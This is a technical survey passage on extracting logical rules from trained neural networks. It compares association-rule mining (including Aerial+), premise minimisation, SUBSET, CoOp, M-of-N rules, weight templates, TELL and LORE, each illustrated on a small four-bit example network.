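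Both algorithms return the same frequent sets, so the choice between them only affects time and memory. The list of sets is often far too long to use. Dierckx, Veroneze and Nijssen point out in *RL-Net* that selecting good patterns from such a list requires a second search, exponential in the number of patterns the first one found. They note that methods that build a rule by repeatedly adding the most promising condition are faster but can miss good rules.

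Such a method is most likely to fail on joint effects. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two bits, X and Y, is on, and all four combinations are equally common. Each condition on one bit alone then has a confidence of 0.5, the same as the overall share of yes, so none looks promising. But "X and not Y" has a confidence of 1. Apriori and FP-Growth would find this pair because they discard sets only for low support, not for low confidence.

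### Bringing in the network

The supports come from the data alone. The network's answers can enter before the mining or after it.

*Labeling first* means running every row through the network, adding the network's answer to the row as one more item, and mining only rules that end in that item. This takes one query per row. The added item has to be the network's answer, not the one recorded in the data. The recorded answer for the row with B, C and D is no, so the confidence of "if B and C, then yes" would be 5/6, or 0.83, with the recorded answers, but it is 1 with the network's.

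*Mining first* means finding the frequent sets without looking at the answers, then querying the network with each set held on while the other bits vary. With B and C held on, only A and D are free, so four queries cover every case. All four return yes, which proves the rule "if B and C, then yes". The same check refutes "if A, then yes". Mining first takes more queries than labeling first if there are many frequent sets, but it can test combinations that no row contains.

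For a single unit, computing the worst-case sum can replace the queries. With B and C both on, this sum at hidden unit 2 is −3 + 2 + 2 = 1, so the unit always fires.

### A companion input with zero weight

Suppose the data has a fifth bit, E, that is on in exactly the six rows where A is on. The network receives E, but its weights into both hidden units are zero, so it has no effect on the output. E has a support of 0.30, and its confidence is 1 because all six rows give yes. Labeling first therefore still yields the rule "if E, then yes", with the same support and confidence as "if A, then yes".

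More rows of the same kind wouldn't help. Here are three possible conditions for hidden unit 1:

$$2A - 2D > 1, \qquad 2E - 2D > 1, \qquad A + E - 2D > 1.$$

A network with the condition $2A - 2D > 1$ uses A but not E. One with $2E - 2D > 1$ uses E but not A, and one with $A + E - 2D > 1$ needs both. The three networks agree on all twenty rows, so labeling first produces the same rules for each. E goes with yes in the data, but only inputs where A and E differ can show whether the network depends on E.

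Holding a set of bits on while varying the others produces such inputs. The other bits can take their values from the twenty rows or run through every combination. The table gives the share of yes-answers for the original network with E added.

| Held on | Confidence in the data | Other bits as in the twenty rows | All combinations of other bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
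| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| E | 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| A, E | 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Holding E on gives the same result as holding nothing on. The confidence of 1 came from comparing rows that differ in A as well as E, whereas the query changes only E. Holding A on raises the share of yes outputs but doesn't guarantee a yes, and the two failures among the twenty rows are those with only D on. Holding B and C on together gives yes in every case.

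A drawback of these queries is that an input with E on and A off is unlike anything in the training data. The query result describes only this particular network. All three conditions fit the training data equally well, so a second training run from different starting weights might produce a network that does rely on E.

### Aerial+ and its autoencoder

*Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Groth and Degeler, 2025) introduces Aerial+, a method that queries a neural network instead of counting sets. Aerial+ trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and reads associations between a table's columns from it. The method is relevant here because it queries a network with a set of values held on, and because the paper compares it with exhaustive miners, though it does not extract rules from a classifier.

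Aerial+ adds random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to every bit of a one-hot row and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The noisy row then passes through an autoencoder, which has one to three shrinking layers and a mirrored set of growing ones. The narrow middle can't store every detail of a row, so the network has to learn which values tend to occur together. At the output, a softmax function turns the numbers for each attribute into probabilities that add up to 1. Training compares these probabilities with the original row, without the noise. More than two passes through the data brought no improvement.

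To look for rules, Aerial+ builds a *test vector*. The authors' example has two attributes, weather (cold or warm) and beverage (tea, coffee or soda). Every value starts with an equal share, which is 0.5 for each kind of weather and 0.33 for each beverage. To test "warm", Aerial+ sets warm to 1 and cold to 0, leaves the beverages at 0.33, and runs the vector through the autoencoder. Suppose the output gives warm a probability of 0.7 and soda 0.86. Two thresholds then decide whether there is a rule:

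- The marked value has to come back with a probability of at least 0.5 (the antecedent threshold, $\tau_a$). Warm passes.
- Any other value whose probability exceeds 0.8 (the consequent threshold, $\tau_c$) becomes a conclusion. Soda passes, so the rule is "if the weather is warm, then soda".

The antecedent threshold $\tau_a$ acts roughly like a minimum support, since an autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce a combination that was rare in its training data. The consequent threshold $\tau_c$ acts like a minimum confidence. On all five test datasets, raising $\tau_a$ gave fewer rules with higher average support and left the confidence almost unchanged, while raising $\tau_c$ gave fewer rules with higher support and confidence. Aerial+ drops values that fail the antecedent threshold before it forms larger combinations, much as Apriori does.

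Karabulut and colleagues compared Aerial+ with seven other methods, including the exhaustive miners FP-Growth and HMine. They limited rules to at most two premises. The exhaustive miners used a minimum confidence of 0.8 and a minimum support of half the average support of Aerial+'s rules. In the table, "exhaustive" means FP-Growth and HMine, which find the same rules.

| Dataset | Rows | Attributes | Rules, Aerial+ | Rules, exhaustive | Average support, Aerial+ / exhaustive | Average confidence, Aerial+ / exhaustive |
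|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 286 | 9 | 50 | 94 | 0.39 / 0.34 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| Congressional Voting | 435 | 16 | 149 | 1,764 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 22 | 321 | 1,180 | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Chess | 3,196 | 35 | 16,522 | 30,087 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.95 / 0.93 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57 | 43,996 | 125,223 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.92 |

Every row of every dataset met the premises of at least one rule, for Aerial+ and the exhaustive miners alike. The preprint gives these run times in seconds, measured on a server processor without parallel execution and with Aerial+'s training included:

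| Dataset | Aerial+ | FP-Growth | HMine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Congressional Voting | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Mushroom | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Chess | 0.22 | 12.43 | 0.70 |
| Spambase | 1.92 | 21.4 | 2.14 |

Aerial+ was slower than FP-Growth and HMine on the three datasets with the fewest attributes. It was much faster than FP-Growth on the other two, but only about 10% faster than HMine on Spambase. Its advantage should grow with longer rules. With three or four premises per rule and a minimum support of 0.05, the exhaustive miners produced millions of rules on Chess and Spambase and ran for hours.

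The shorter rule lists are harder to judge. An exhaustive miner returns every rule that meets its thresholds, so a shorter list must leave some out. On the voting records, Aerial+ missed at least 1,615 rules that hold with a confidence of 0.8 or more. The missing rules seem to matter little for prediction. Three programs built classifiers from the rules or frequent sets that Aerial+ and FP-Growth mined. In fifteen comparisons, the classifiers built from Aerial+'s output were less accurate three times, by at most 0.3 percentage points. On Spambase, one of the programs, CORELS, reached 87.3% accuracy in about 5 seconds with Aerial+'s 1,409 sets, and 85.4% in about 21 minutes with FP-Growth's 275,003. But a list that is good enough for prediction may still lack the rule that explains a particular case.

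Aerial+ is weaker on tables with few rows. *Discovering Association Rules in High-Dimensional Small Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2025) tested it on gene expression tables with about 18,000 columns and between 6 and 86 rows. FP-Growth was faster up to about 30 columns. Beyond that Aerial+ was faster, eventually by a factor of ten to a hundred. But on 100-column versions of the four tables with more than six rows, the average confidence of its rules was only 0.55 to 0.64. The autoencoder's probabilities are estimates, and with so little data a high probability can be far from the rule's actual confidence. Starting the autoencoder from weights based on TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of artificial tables, raised the average confidence on all five tables.

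*Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (Karabulut, Daza and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to any model that can estimate the probability of one value given some others. Its program, TabProbe, gives a pretrained model such as TabPFN the whole table as context and has it predict each column in turn, with no further training. On five tables of about 100 rows, TabProbe found 286 to 378 rules on average, depending on the model, while FP-Growth found 430 to 1,462, depending on the minimum support. The average confidence was 83–86% for TabProbe's rules and 90–92% for FP-Growth's.

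One could apply these methods to a classifier by adding its answers to the table as a column. That would be labeling first, with a learned estimate instead of a count, and E would cause the same problem. Every row with E on has the answer yes, so an accurate model of the table should predict yes from E, whether or not the classifier uses E.

Sending the test vector straight to the classifier carries a different risk, because the result depends on how the network handles fractions, which it never receives in normal use. With A on and the other bits at 0.5, the weighted sum at hidden unit 1 of the small network is 2 − 1 = 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold of 1, so the network outputs no. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 changes none of the network's outputs for real inputs, but the same test vector now produces yes. Aerial+'s autoencoder at least receives fractions during training, because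 of the noise.

### Rare combinations

A minimum support saves work by excluding rare sets, but some of those sets may settle the output. If we raise the minimum for the twenty rows from 0.25 to 0.35, both A and the pair {B, C} drop out. Only the single bits B and C remain, each with a confidence of 0.67, which leaves no rule worth keeping.

Lowering the minimum support can produce false rules. At 0.05, a single row is enough to make a set frequent, so B with D and C with D both qualify. Both occur only in the row with B, C and D, where the output is yes, so both rules have a confidence of 1. But the network outputs no when only B and D are on, or only C and D. Mining first and then querying the network catches the error, because holding B and D on gives yes in just two of the four remaining cases. A low minimum support is much safer when queries check the results, though the number of sets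 to check rises quickly as the minimum falls.

A minimum support is most likely to exclude long rules. If ten bits are each on half the time, independently of one another, all ten are on together in about one row in 1,024. A minimum can also exclude rules for rare outputs. If the network outputs yes for 1% of the rows, a set that occurs only with yes can't reach a support of 5%. Setting the minimum as a share of the rows with each output solves the problem for rare outputs, but not for long rules.

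How much is lost depends on the data. Karabulut and colleagues varied FP-Growth's minimum support and measured the accuracy of the resulting classifiers. On Chess, a Bayesian rule learner's accuracy rose from 66% to 96% as the minimum fell from 0.5 to 0.1, so the less common combinations clearly mattered. On Mushroom, CORELS's accuracy fell from 99% at a minimum of 0.4 to 90% at 0.01. They found no single setting that worked everywhere. Apart from their effect on accuracy, rare combinations may be what one is looking for. The 2025 gene expression study makes this point about anomalies, which rules with low support can explain better.

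Unlike mining, the flip test doesn't need a combination to be common, because it can work from a single row. Mining can't show that D cancels A if no row contains both.

Mining a table of all possible inputs would remove this gap. For the small network, the table has sixteen rows labeled with the network's answers, and absent values count as items. Every single item then has a support of 0.5, every pair of values from different attributes 0.25 and every triple 0.125, so the minimum support limits the length of a rule. A confidence of 1 means that the set is sufficient. With a minimum support of 0.25, only "A, not D" and "B, C" have a confidence of 1 for yes, and together they are the network's whole formula. For a network with 228 bits, one can only mine a sample of possible inputs. A set of ten premises would still appear in only about one in 1,024 random settings of independent bits, and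 its support would no longer indicate how often the combination occurs in practice.

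## Choosing the premises of each rule

The searches for decisive bits and frequent sets produced two candidates for the answer yes, the bit A and the pair B and C. "If B and C, then yes" needs no other premises, since it holds for every input, and it needs both of these because neither is enough alone. "If A, then yes" is incomplete, because D can cancel A. Adding the premise "not D" leaves four inputs, all with the answer yes.

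In a larger network it is harder to see which premises are missing and which are unnecessary. One can start with a short candidate rule and add premises until it holds, or start with a full description of an input and remove the premises that aren't needed.

### Removing one premise at a time

Each rule starts with the state of every bit in an input as a premise. Together these premises determine the output. The procedure then tests them one at a time, permanently removing a premise if the remaining ones still determine the output and keeping it otherwise. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes this procedure for explaining single decisions of a neural network. The following example applies it to the input with only A on.

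| Premise tested | Premises left without it | Output still fixed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not B, not C, not D | no | keep |
| not B | A, not C, not D | yes | drop |
| not C | A, not D | yes | drop |
| not D | A | no | keep |

One pass through the premises is enough, because if the output isn't fixed without a certain premise, it still won't be fixed after other premises are removed. The result, "A and not D", is a minimal sufficient set of premises. Logicians call the conjunction of such a set a *prime implicant*.

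The order of the tests can change the resulting rule. When A, B and C are on and D is off, testing A first leads to "B and C", while testing B and C first leads to "A and not D". The order can also affect the rule's length. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) describes a unit that fires when $5x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 > 2.5$. With all three inputs on, testing $x_1$ first removes it and leaves the rule "if $x_2$ and $x_3$", although "if $x_1$" would be enough.

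In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *minimal* set from a *minimum* set, which has the fewest members possible. They point out that choosing a good testing order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

Testing each premise separately and then dropping all those that pass is unsafe. When A, B and C are on and D is off, all four premises would pass, leaving a rule with no premises. FAME avoids this error by bounding the combined effect of a group of inputs, so it can drop the whole group at once. Boumazouza and colleagues applied it to a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, although the guarantee covers only limited changes to the image. The bound can also overestimate the combined effect, so some unnecessary premises may remain.

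Removing premises one by one suits a user who wants the reason for a single decision. It takes only one check per input, but each check must cover every setting of the bits left free. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), a first version using a logic solver took hours to compute explanations.

### When an absent value must be a premise

Towell and Shavlik note that, in a rule for a single unit, a bit with a positive weight can appear only unnegated and a bit with a negative weight only negated. Turning on a bit with a negative weight can only lower the unit's sum, so requiring it to be on never helps the unit fire.

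The same holds for a whole network if switching on a bit can never turn a yes into a no. Mathematicians call such a function positive, and *Linear separation of connected dominating sets in graphs* (2016) states that the prime implicants of a positive function contain no negated variables. The small network would be positive without D. Rules for no give each input the opposite sign. The small network has four minimal rules for no: "not A and not B", "not A and not C", "D and not B", and "D and not C".

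A bit that can push the output either way may need to be a positive premise in one rule and a negated premise in another. This happens to X when one hidden unit fires for "X and not Y" and another fires for "Y and not X".

Whether "not D" is necessary also depends on which inputs the rule has to cover. None of the twenty rows contains both A and D, so a rule that only summarizes those rows can leave out "not D". But A and D are separate attributes, so a new record could contain both, and a rule that will be applied to new records needs the extra premise. If A and D were two values of the same attribute, no legal input would contain both, and "if A, then yes" would be complete.

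Negated premises can also reduce the number of rules. Lal and Mithal's tomato network classifies a red tomato as ripe if it is medium or big. The single rule "if red and not small, then ripe" replaces two rules, one for medium tomatoes and one for big ones.

### Removing rules that others cover

Removing premises from each of the twelve yes-rows gives "A and not D" six times and "B and C" six times, so only two rules remain after removing duplicates. A rule is also redundant if it contains all the premises of another rule with the same output. For example, "if A and B and not D, then yes" adds nothing to "if A and not D, then yes".

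Sometimes two rules together make a third unnecessary, although neither does so alone. Suppose a network answers yes for "X and Y" and for "not X and Z". "Y and Z" is then also a minimal sufficient set. But every input with Y and Z on already falls under the first rule if X is on and the second if X is off, so leaving out the third rule doesn't change any answer.

The rule "if Y and Z, then yes" may still be worth keeping for a user whose records have gaps. If Y and Z are on and X is missing, neither of the first two rules applies, but this one still gives the answer.

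### The size of the search

A rule can require a bit to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. With $n$ bits, $3^n$ conjunctions are therefore possible, which is 81 for four bits, about 3.5 billion for 20, and about $6 \times 10^{108}$ for the 228 bits of the promoter network. If a rule can only require one particular nucleotide at each of the 57 positions or ignore that position, $5^{57}$ conjunctions still remain, or about $7 \times 10^{39}$.

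Working on one unit at a time reduces the number of possible premise combinations from $3^n$ to $2^n$ for $n$ inputs, or from 3.5 billion to about a million for 20 inputs. For a single unit, the sign of each weight determines whether a bit can appear as present or as absent, so the only remaining choice is whether to include it.

For a single unit and a single example, sorting the inputs can replace the search. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, start from the worst-case sum with every input free. They calculate how much each input's actual value improves the sum over its worst value, then add these improvements from largest to smallest until the sum is positive. The inputs whose improvements were added form a smallest sufficient set.

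For hidden unit 1 of the small network, the worst case is A off and D on, which gives −2 − 1 = −3 after subtracting the threshold. Turning A on adds 2, and turning D off adds another 2. Both are needed to get above zero, so the rule is "A and not D".

In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, a classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young from which of four stations the listener likes. The worst-case score is −12.26, and one listener's answers add 6.43, 5.90, 2.49 and 0. The first two add up to 12.33, which is more than 12.26, so liking the first station and disliking the second determines the prediction, whatever the listener thinks of the other two. The method can also list all the minimal sets for an input, with only a short computation between one set and the next, but the full list can take very long because there may be exponentially many sets.

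### SUBSET

A complete description of a unit includes every combination of inputs that makes it fire. Towell and Shavlik wrote a program called SUBSET to find these combinations, modeling it on earlier methods by Saito and Nakano and by Fu. They compared their own M-of-N method with it.

For each unit, SUBSET first looks for sets of positive weights that add up to more than the threshold. For each set, it looks for the smallest sets of negative weights that would cancel the surplus. The rule requires all bits in the positive set to be on and at least one bit in each cancelling set to be off.

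At hidden unit 1, A's weight of 2 exceeds the threshold by 1. D's weight of −2 can cancel this surplus, so the rule is "A and not D". At hidden unit 2, B and C together exceed the threshold, and no negative weight can cancel the surplus, so the rule is "B and C".

The number of possible sets doubles with every additional input. Saito and Nakano kept the search manageable by allowing at most four premises per rule, but still found more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of rules per unit instead, because they thought some of their rules might need many premises. SUBSET still produced 322 rules with 1,582 premises for the promoter problem, and few people could get an overview of so many rules, even though each one is easy to read.

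### CoOp

*Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks* (Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger) presents a more efficient search called CoOp. It finds all minimal *coalitions*, which are sets of inputs that make a unit fire whatever the other inputs are, and all minimal *oppositions*, which keep it from firing.

CoOp sorts the inputs by weight and adds the heaviest first. Once it finds a coalition, it skips all larger sets that contain that coalition. If a set and all its extensions fail, CoOp also skips the sets that replace its last member with a lighter input.

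In one of their examples, a unit has weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is at least 4. Inputs are 1 when on and −1 when off, so the worst case subtracts the weight of every input outside the set.

| Weights of the inputs held on | Worst-case sum | Coalition? |
|---|---|---|
| none | −11 | no |
| 5 | −1 | no |
| 5, 3 | 5 | yes |
| 5, 2 | 3 | no |
| 5, 2, 1 | 5 | yes |
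| 5, 1 | 1 | no |
| 3 | −5 | no |
| 3, 2 | −1 | no |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | no |

The search ends at the last line because if the three lighter inputs together can't make the unit fire, no set without the heaviest input can. By then, CoOp has examined nine of the sixteen sets and found both minimal coalitions.

On random units with up to 20 inputs, CoOp visited only a small fraction of the sets, and an improved version visited about four sets for each coalition it found. But the number of coalitions can be very large. For example, if 20 inputs have equal weights and the threshold is zero, any ten of them form a minimal coalition, which makes 184,756 rules.

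Bader and colleagues also tried CoOp on the MONK's problems, a benchmark in which a program classifies 432 robots by six attributes, such as head shape and jacket color. CoOp recovered the correct rules for all three problems from small trained networks. One rule was "if the body is not an octagon and the color is not blue". Without negation, this would take six rules that name the allowed shapes and colors. In another problem, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value, and CoOp needed 15 rules of six premises each to express this.

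CoOp suits users who need a complete and exact account of units with few inputs or very unequal weights. When many inputs are interchangeable, a different kind of rule is much shorter.

### M-of-N rules

An M-of-N rule applies when at least M of its N conditions hold. Suppose a unit fires when at least three of the bits P, Q, R, S and T are on. Describing this with ordinary rules takes ten conjunctions, from PQR to RST, but a single M-of-N rule, "any 3 of 5", replaces them all. The 184,756 rules of CoOp's worst case likewise become "any 10 of 20". An M-of-N rule is an ordinary "and" when M equals N, and an "or" when M is 1.

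M-of-N rules suit neural networks because a unit with equal weights counts its active inputs. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) revived these rules for image-recognition networks, treating each one as a threshold unit with binary weights and a threshold of M.

The weights don't have to be equal for a unit to be an "any $k$ of $n$" rule. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) gives a quick test. Rewrite each negative weight as a positive weight on the negated input and adjust the threshold to match. The unit is then exactly "any $k$ of $n$" if the $k$ smallest weights together reach the threshold and the $k-1$ largest don't. With weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8, the two smallest weights add up to 0.8 and the largest alone is only 0.5, so the unit is "any 2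 of 5". This one rule replaces ten conjunctions.

A single irrelevant input can make this test fail. A unit with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 is active when at least 3 of its first 6 inputs are on, and the seventh input never changes the result. But the test covers all seven inputs, so it fails, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm then returns a long nested formula.

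Towell and Shavlik's method, MofN, deals with uneven weights and irrelevant inputs in six steps:

1. Group similar weights at each unit by repeatedly merging the two closest groups, until no two groups are less than 0.25 apart.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that can't change whether the unit fires, and groups that never do so on the training examples.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units fire.
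5. Write each unit as a weighted count of true conditions that has to exceed the threshold.
6. Replace the weighted count with plain M-of-N rules, unless that would take more than five of them.

In one of their examples, a unit has seven inputs. After averaging, four have a weight of 1.1 and three have a weight of 6.1. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, while two heavy inputs alone add up to 12.2. For any threshold between these two sums, the light inputs make no difference, and the rule is "any 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

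Step 6 can be worthwhile even with two groups. In another of their examples, four conditions have a weight of 5.1, three have a weight of 3.5, and the threshold is 10. The unit fires if two of the four hold, if one of the four and two of the three hold, or if all three hold. These three rules replace 19 ordinary conjunctions.

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on the promoter and splice-junction problems. The promoter problem has 106 DNA strings, half of them promoters. For the splice-junction problem, they drew 1,000 strings of 60 nucleotides from a larger collection. The networks started from rules in the biological literature and then learned from the examples. On the training examples, MofN's rules agreed with the network in 99% of promoter cases and 93% of splice-junction cases, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET. On new promoter examples, MofN's rules and the network did not differ statistically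 significantly in accuracy.

The promoter network became nine rules, fewer than the 14 it started from. In one of them, a T at a certain position counts toward the rule, and a C or a G there prevents it from applying. Other rules still have numerical weights, because step 6 couldn't remove them. Towell and Shavlik found that a single SUBSET rule is often easier to understand than a single MofN rule, but that MofN's complete rule sets are usually easier to understand.

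Removing weak links can make the rules more accurate than the network. On the MONK's problems, MofN's rules usually became correct for all 432 robots after fewer training examples than the network needed. Towell and Shavlik think that chance patterns among the weak links caused the network's remaining errors. MofN is therefore better suited to replacing the network with rules than to explaining its mistakes.

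MofN also requires a network built from existing rules, whose weights tend to fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik add that DNA problems may suit M-of-N rules unusually well, since a promoter may need only a certain number of several possible chemical bonds.

### Weight templates

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer skip the clustering and compare a unit's weights with ideal patterns called templates. A template for "any $n$ of $m$" gives $m$ inputs a weight of $p$ or $-p$ and the rest a weight of zero. With inputs coded as 1 and −1, its bias is $(1+m-2n)p$.

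A unit with ten inputs has 393,660 possible templates, and one with 20 inputs has over 46 billion. But for a given $m$, the best template always uses the $m$ inputs with the largest absolute weights and gives them the same signs as their weights. The sign of the unit's bias also rules out about half the values of $n$. This leaves only 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for 20.

The method then finds the $p$ that brings each template closest to the real weights:

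$$p = \frac{S_m + (1+m-2n)\,b}{m + (1+m-2n)^2},$$

where $S_m$ is the sum of the $m$ largest absolute weights and $b$ is the unit's bias. The template with the smallest squared distance from the weights becomes the rule.

In this coding, hidden unit 1 of the small network has weights of 1 for A and −1 for D, and a bias of −1. The template for "2 of A and not D" has a bias of $-p$, and the formula gives $p = 3/3 = 1$, so the template matches the unit exactly. If training had instead produced weights of 1.2 for A, −0.9 for D and 0.1 for B, and a bias of −1.1, the same template would still be the closest. In that case $p$ would be about 1.07, and the squared distance would be only 1.6% of the squared length of the unit's weight vector, bias included.

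A close template can still give a false rule, because many small weights may add up. For example, a unit might have a weight of 1 for one input, 0.2 for each of ten others, and no bias. The nearest template uses the first input alone. But when that input is on (+1) and the other ten are off (−1), the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, and the unit doesn't fire. The squared distance of 29% is a useful warning here. In Alexander and Mozer's tests on simple logic problems, the average squared distance was never above 2.2%.

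On the MONK's problem for which CoOp needed 15 rules, two hidden units gave "at least two of the six" and "at least three of the six", and the output combined them into "at least two but not three". The rules classified all 432 robots correctly. The results on real data, averaged over test examples, were mixed:

| Problem | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |
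| Congressional votes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The promoter rule requires any 5 of 13 particular nucleotides, which would take 1,287 ordinary conjunctions to express. It is much easier to read than MofN's weighted sums, but accuracy is almost seven percentage points lower. Alexander and Mozer expect Towell and Shavlik's method to be more accurate in general, and recommend templates to users who want the nearest simple description of a unit instead of a precise one.

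SUBSET, CoOp, MofN and templates all need the network's weights. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik learned conjunctions and M-of-N rules from the network's answers to queries, and found this more efficient than conventional searches. This method also suits users who can run a network but can't inspect its weights.

### TELL and positive weights

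The search is simpler when no weight is negative, because adding an input to a set can never lower the sum. *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) builds this property into the network during training. Each output of its layer, TELL, is yes when the weights of the active inputs sum to more than the negative of the bias. The rules for that output are the smallest sets of inputs whose weights exceed this threshold when added together.

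AIhub's example unit has weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. TELL's search begins with the largest weight. Since 5 exceeds 2.5, $x_1$ is a rule by itself, and larger sets containing it need no testing. Neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ is enough alone, but their weights add up to 4, which is enough. The complete description is "$x_1$, or $x_2$ and $x_3$".

TELL can find premises such as "not D" using only positive weights, because it gives the layer each input twice, once as it is and once negated. The condition $2A - 2D > 1$ becomes $2A + 2(\text{not } D) > 3$, with two positive weights, and the search finds "A and not D" as before.

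A test by Ragno and colleagues shows how easily a premise gets lost. Their artificial data had five numerical features spread evenly between 0 and 1. The answer was yes if $x_1$ exceeded 0.5 and either $x_2$ exceeded 0.2 or $x_3$ exceeded 0.7. TELL's best run recovered this structure with nearly the right limits. The best runs of four other networks designed to produce logical explanations each gave only "$x_1 > 0.5$".

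Like "if A, then yes", that rule lacks a necessary premise. It is wrong only when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and both other conditions fail, which happens in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7% of cases, so it is still 93% accurate.

On four real datasets, TELL's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the best neural network in the comparison, and the fidelity of its rules ranged from 96% to almost 100%. Each output matches its own rules exactly, but the rules and the network can disagree on the final class because the outputs are not normalized against one another.

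The search can still take exponential time, so Ragno and colleagues encourage small weights during training and remove the smallest ones before it ends. Extracting the rules took about a minute with 768 inputs and 200 bird species. TELL suits someone who is free to choose the network, but it can't give exact rules for an ordinary network already in use. In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, Ragno and colleagues later used a TELL layer to approximate the decisions of networks that classify graphs.

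### LORE and rules for familiar inputs

*Extracting Rules From Neural Networks as Decision Diagrams* (Chorowski and Zurada, 2011) presents LORE, a method designed for multilayer perceptrons with logical or categorical inputs. LORE shortens rules by requiring them to match the network only on the training examples.

LORE first converts the trained network into a form that gives the same results. For each training example, it then derives a partial rule that covers the example and similar inputs. It merges these partial rules into a decision diagram, a chart of successive tests in which different paths can lead to the same next test. Ordinary rules can be read from the diagram. In Chorowski and Zurada's experiments, extraction time was proportional to the network's training time.

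Under this relaxed requirement, a diagram for the small network can leave out D. It tests A first and answers yes if A is on. If A is off, it tests B and then C, and answers yes only if both are on. This diagram agrees with the network on all 20 rows, but on only 13 of the 16 possible inputs (81%). The three errors are the counterexamples to "if A, then yes".

The shorter description is probably better for a user who will see only records like the twenty rows, but it is risky if A and D may occur together in future. As a compromise, Chorowski and Zurada offer a rule format that separates inputs with a known answer from those whose answer is undetermined. An input with both A and D on could then be labelled undetermined instead of wrongly labelled yes, and querying the network would give the answer.

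## Carrying rules through the hidden layers

Flipping bits and mining the rows both produce rules that go straight from inputs to output, such as "if B and C, then yes". The alternative is to describe each unit in terms of the layer just below it, then substitute the descriptions into one another until only inputs are left. In the small network, the output is yes if hidden unit 1 or hidden unit 2 fires. Substituting "A and not D" for unit 1 and "B and C" for unit 2 gives the network's exact formula, including the premise "not D", which the twenty rows alone can't establish.

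The output is no when both hidden units are silent. Unit 1 is silent if A is off or D is on, and unit 2 is silent if B is off or C is off. Picking one condition for each unit gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules, the same four minimal rules for no as before.

The alternatives multiply like this at every layer. If a rule has three premises about hidden units and each premise holds in five different cases, substitution produces 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 rules. Some of these contradict themselves by requiring a bit to be both on and off, and others are duplicates, so both kinds have to be removed after each step. Substitution can also leave rules longer than necessary. If one hidden unit fires for "X and not Y" and another for "X and Y", substitution returns both conjunctions, and a further step has to merge them into "if X, then yes".

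Methods that only query the network avoid this growth.

### What substitution requires of the hidden units

The small network is an easy case because its units are either on or off. Suppose instead that two smooth hidden units have values $h_1$ and $h_2$ between 0 and 1, that the output is yes when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.2$, and that we call a unit "on" above 0.5. The values 0.7 and 0.3 give no, while 0.95 and 0.3 give yes, but in both cases unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, so no rule about "on" and "off" can describe this output. If the hidden units only take a few values, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95, a rule can refer to each value separately, but with hundreds of values the rules become a long table.

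The hidden units also need few connections, since every extra input doubles the number of patterns that a unit's rules have to cover.

Units that compute $\max(0, z)$, known as ReLU units, have no upper limit but do have a natural cut at zero. Schmitt (2026), in *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, uses the fact that once we know which ReLU units are active, the rest of the network is a single linear formula. The resulting logic trees keep the network's classification power, but the method allows only one layer of ReLU units and requires a separate network input for every combination of attributes. Ten attributes already need 1,024 inputs. (Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules also converts ReLU networks exactly.)

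### Pruning and clustering in NeuroRule

Most networks don't meet these requirements after ordinary training. In the 1990s, Lu and colleagues dealt with this by simplifying the network before extracting rules. In their main example, their method, NeuroRule, had to sort 1,000 database records into Group A and Group B. People under 40 belong to Group A if they earn 50,000 to 100,000, people from 40 to 59 if they earn 75,000 to 125,000, and older people if they earn 25,000 to 75,000. The data contained some random noise and seven attributes not used in the definition.

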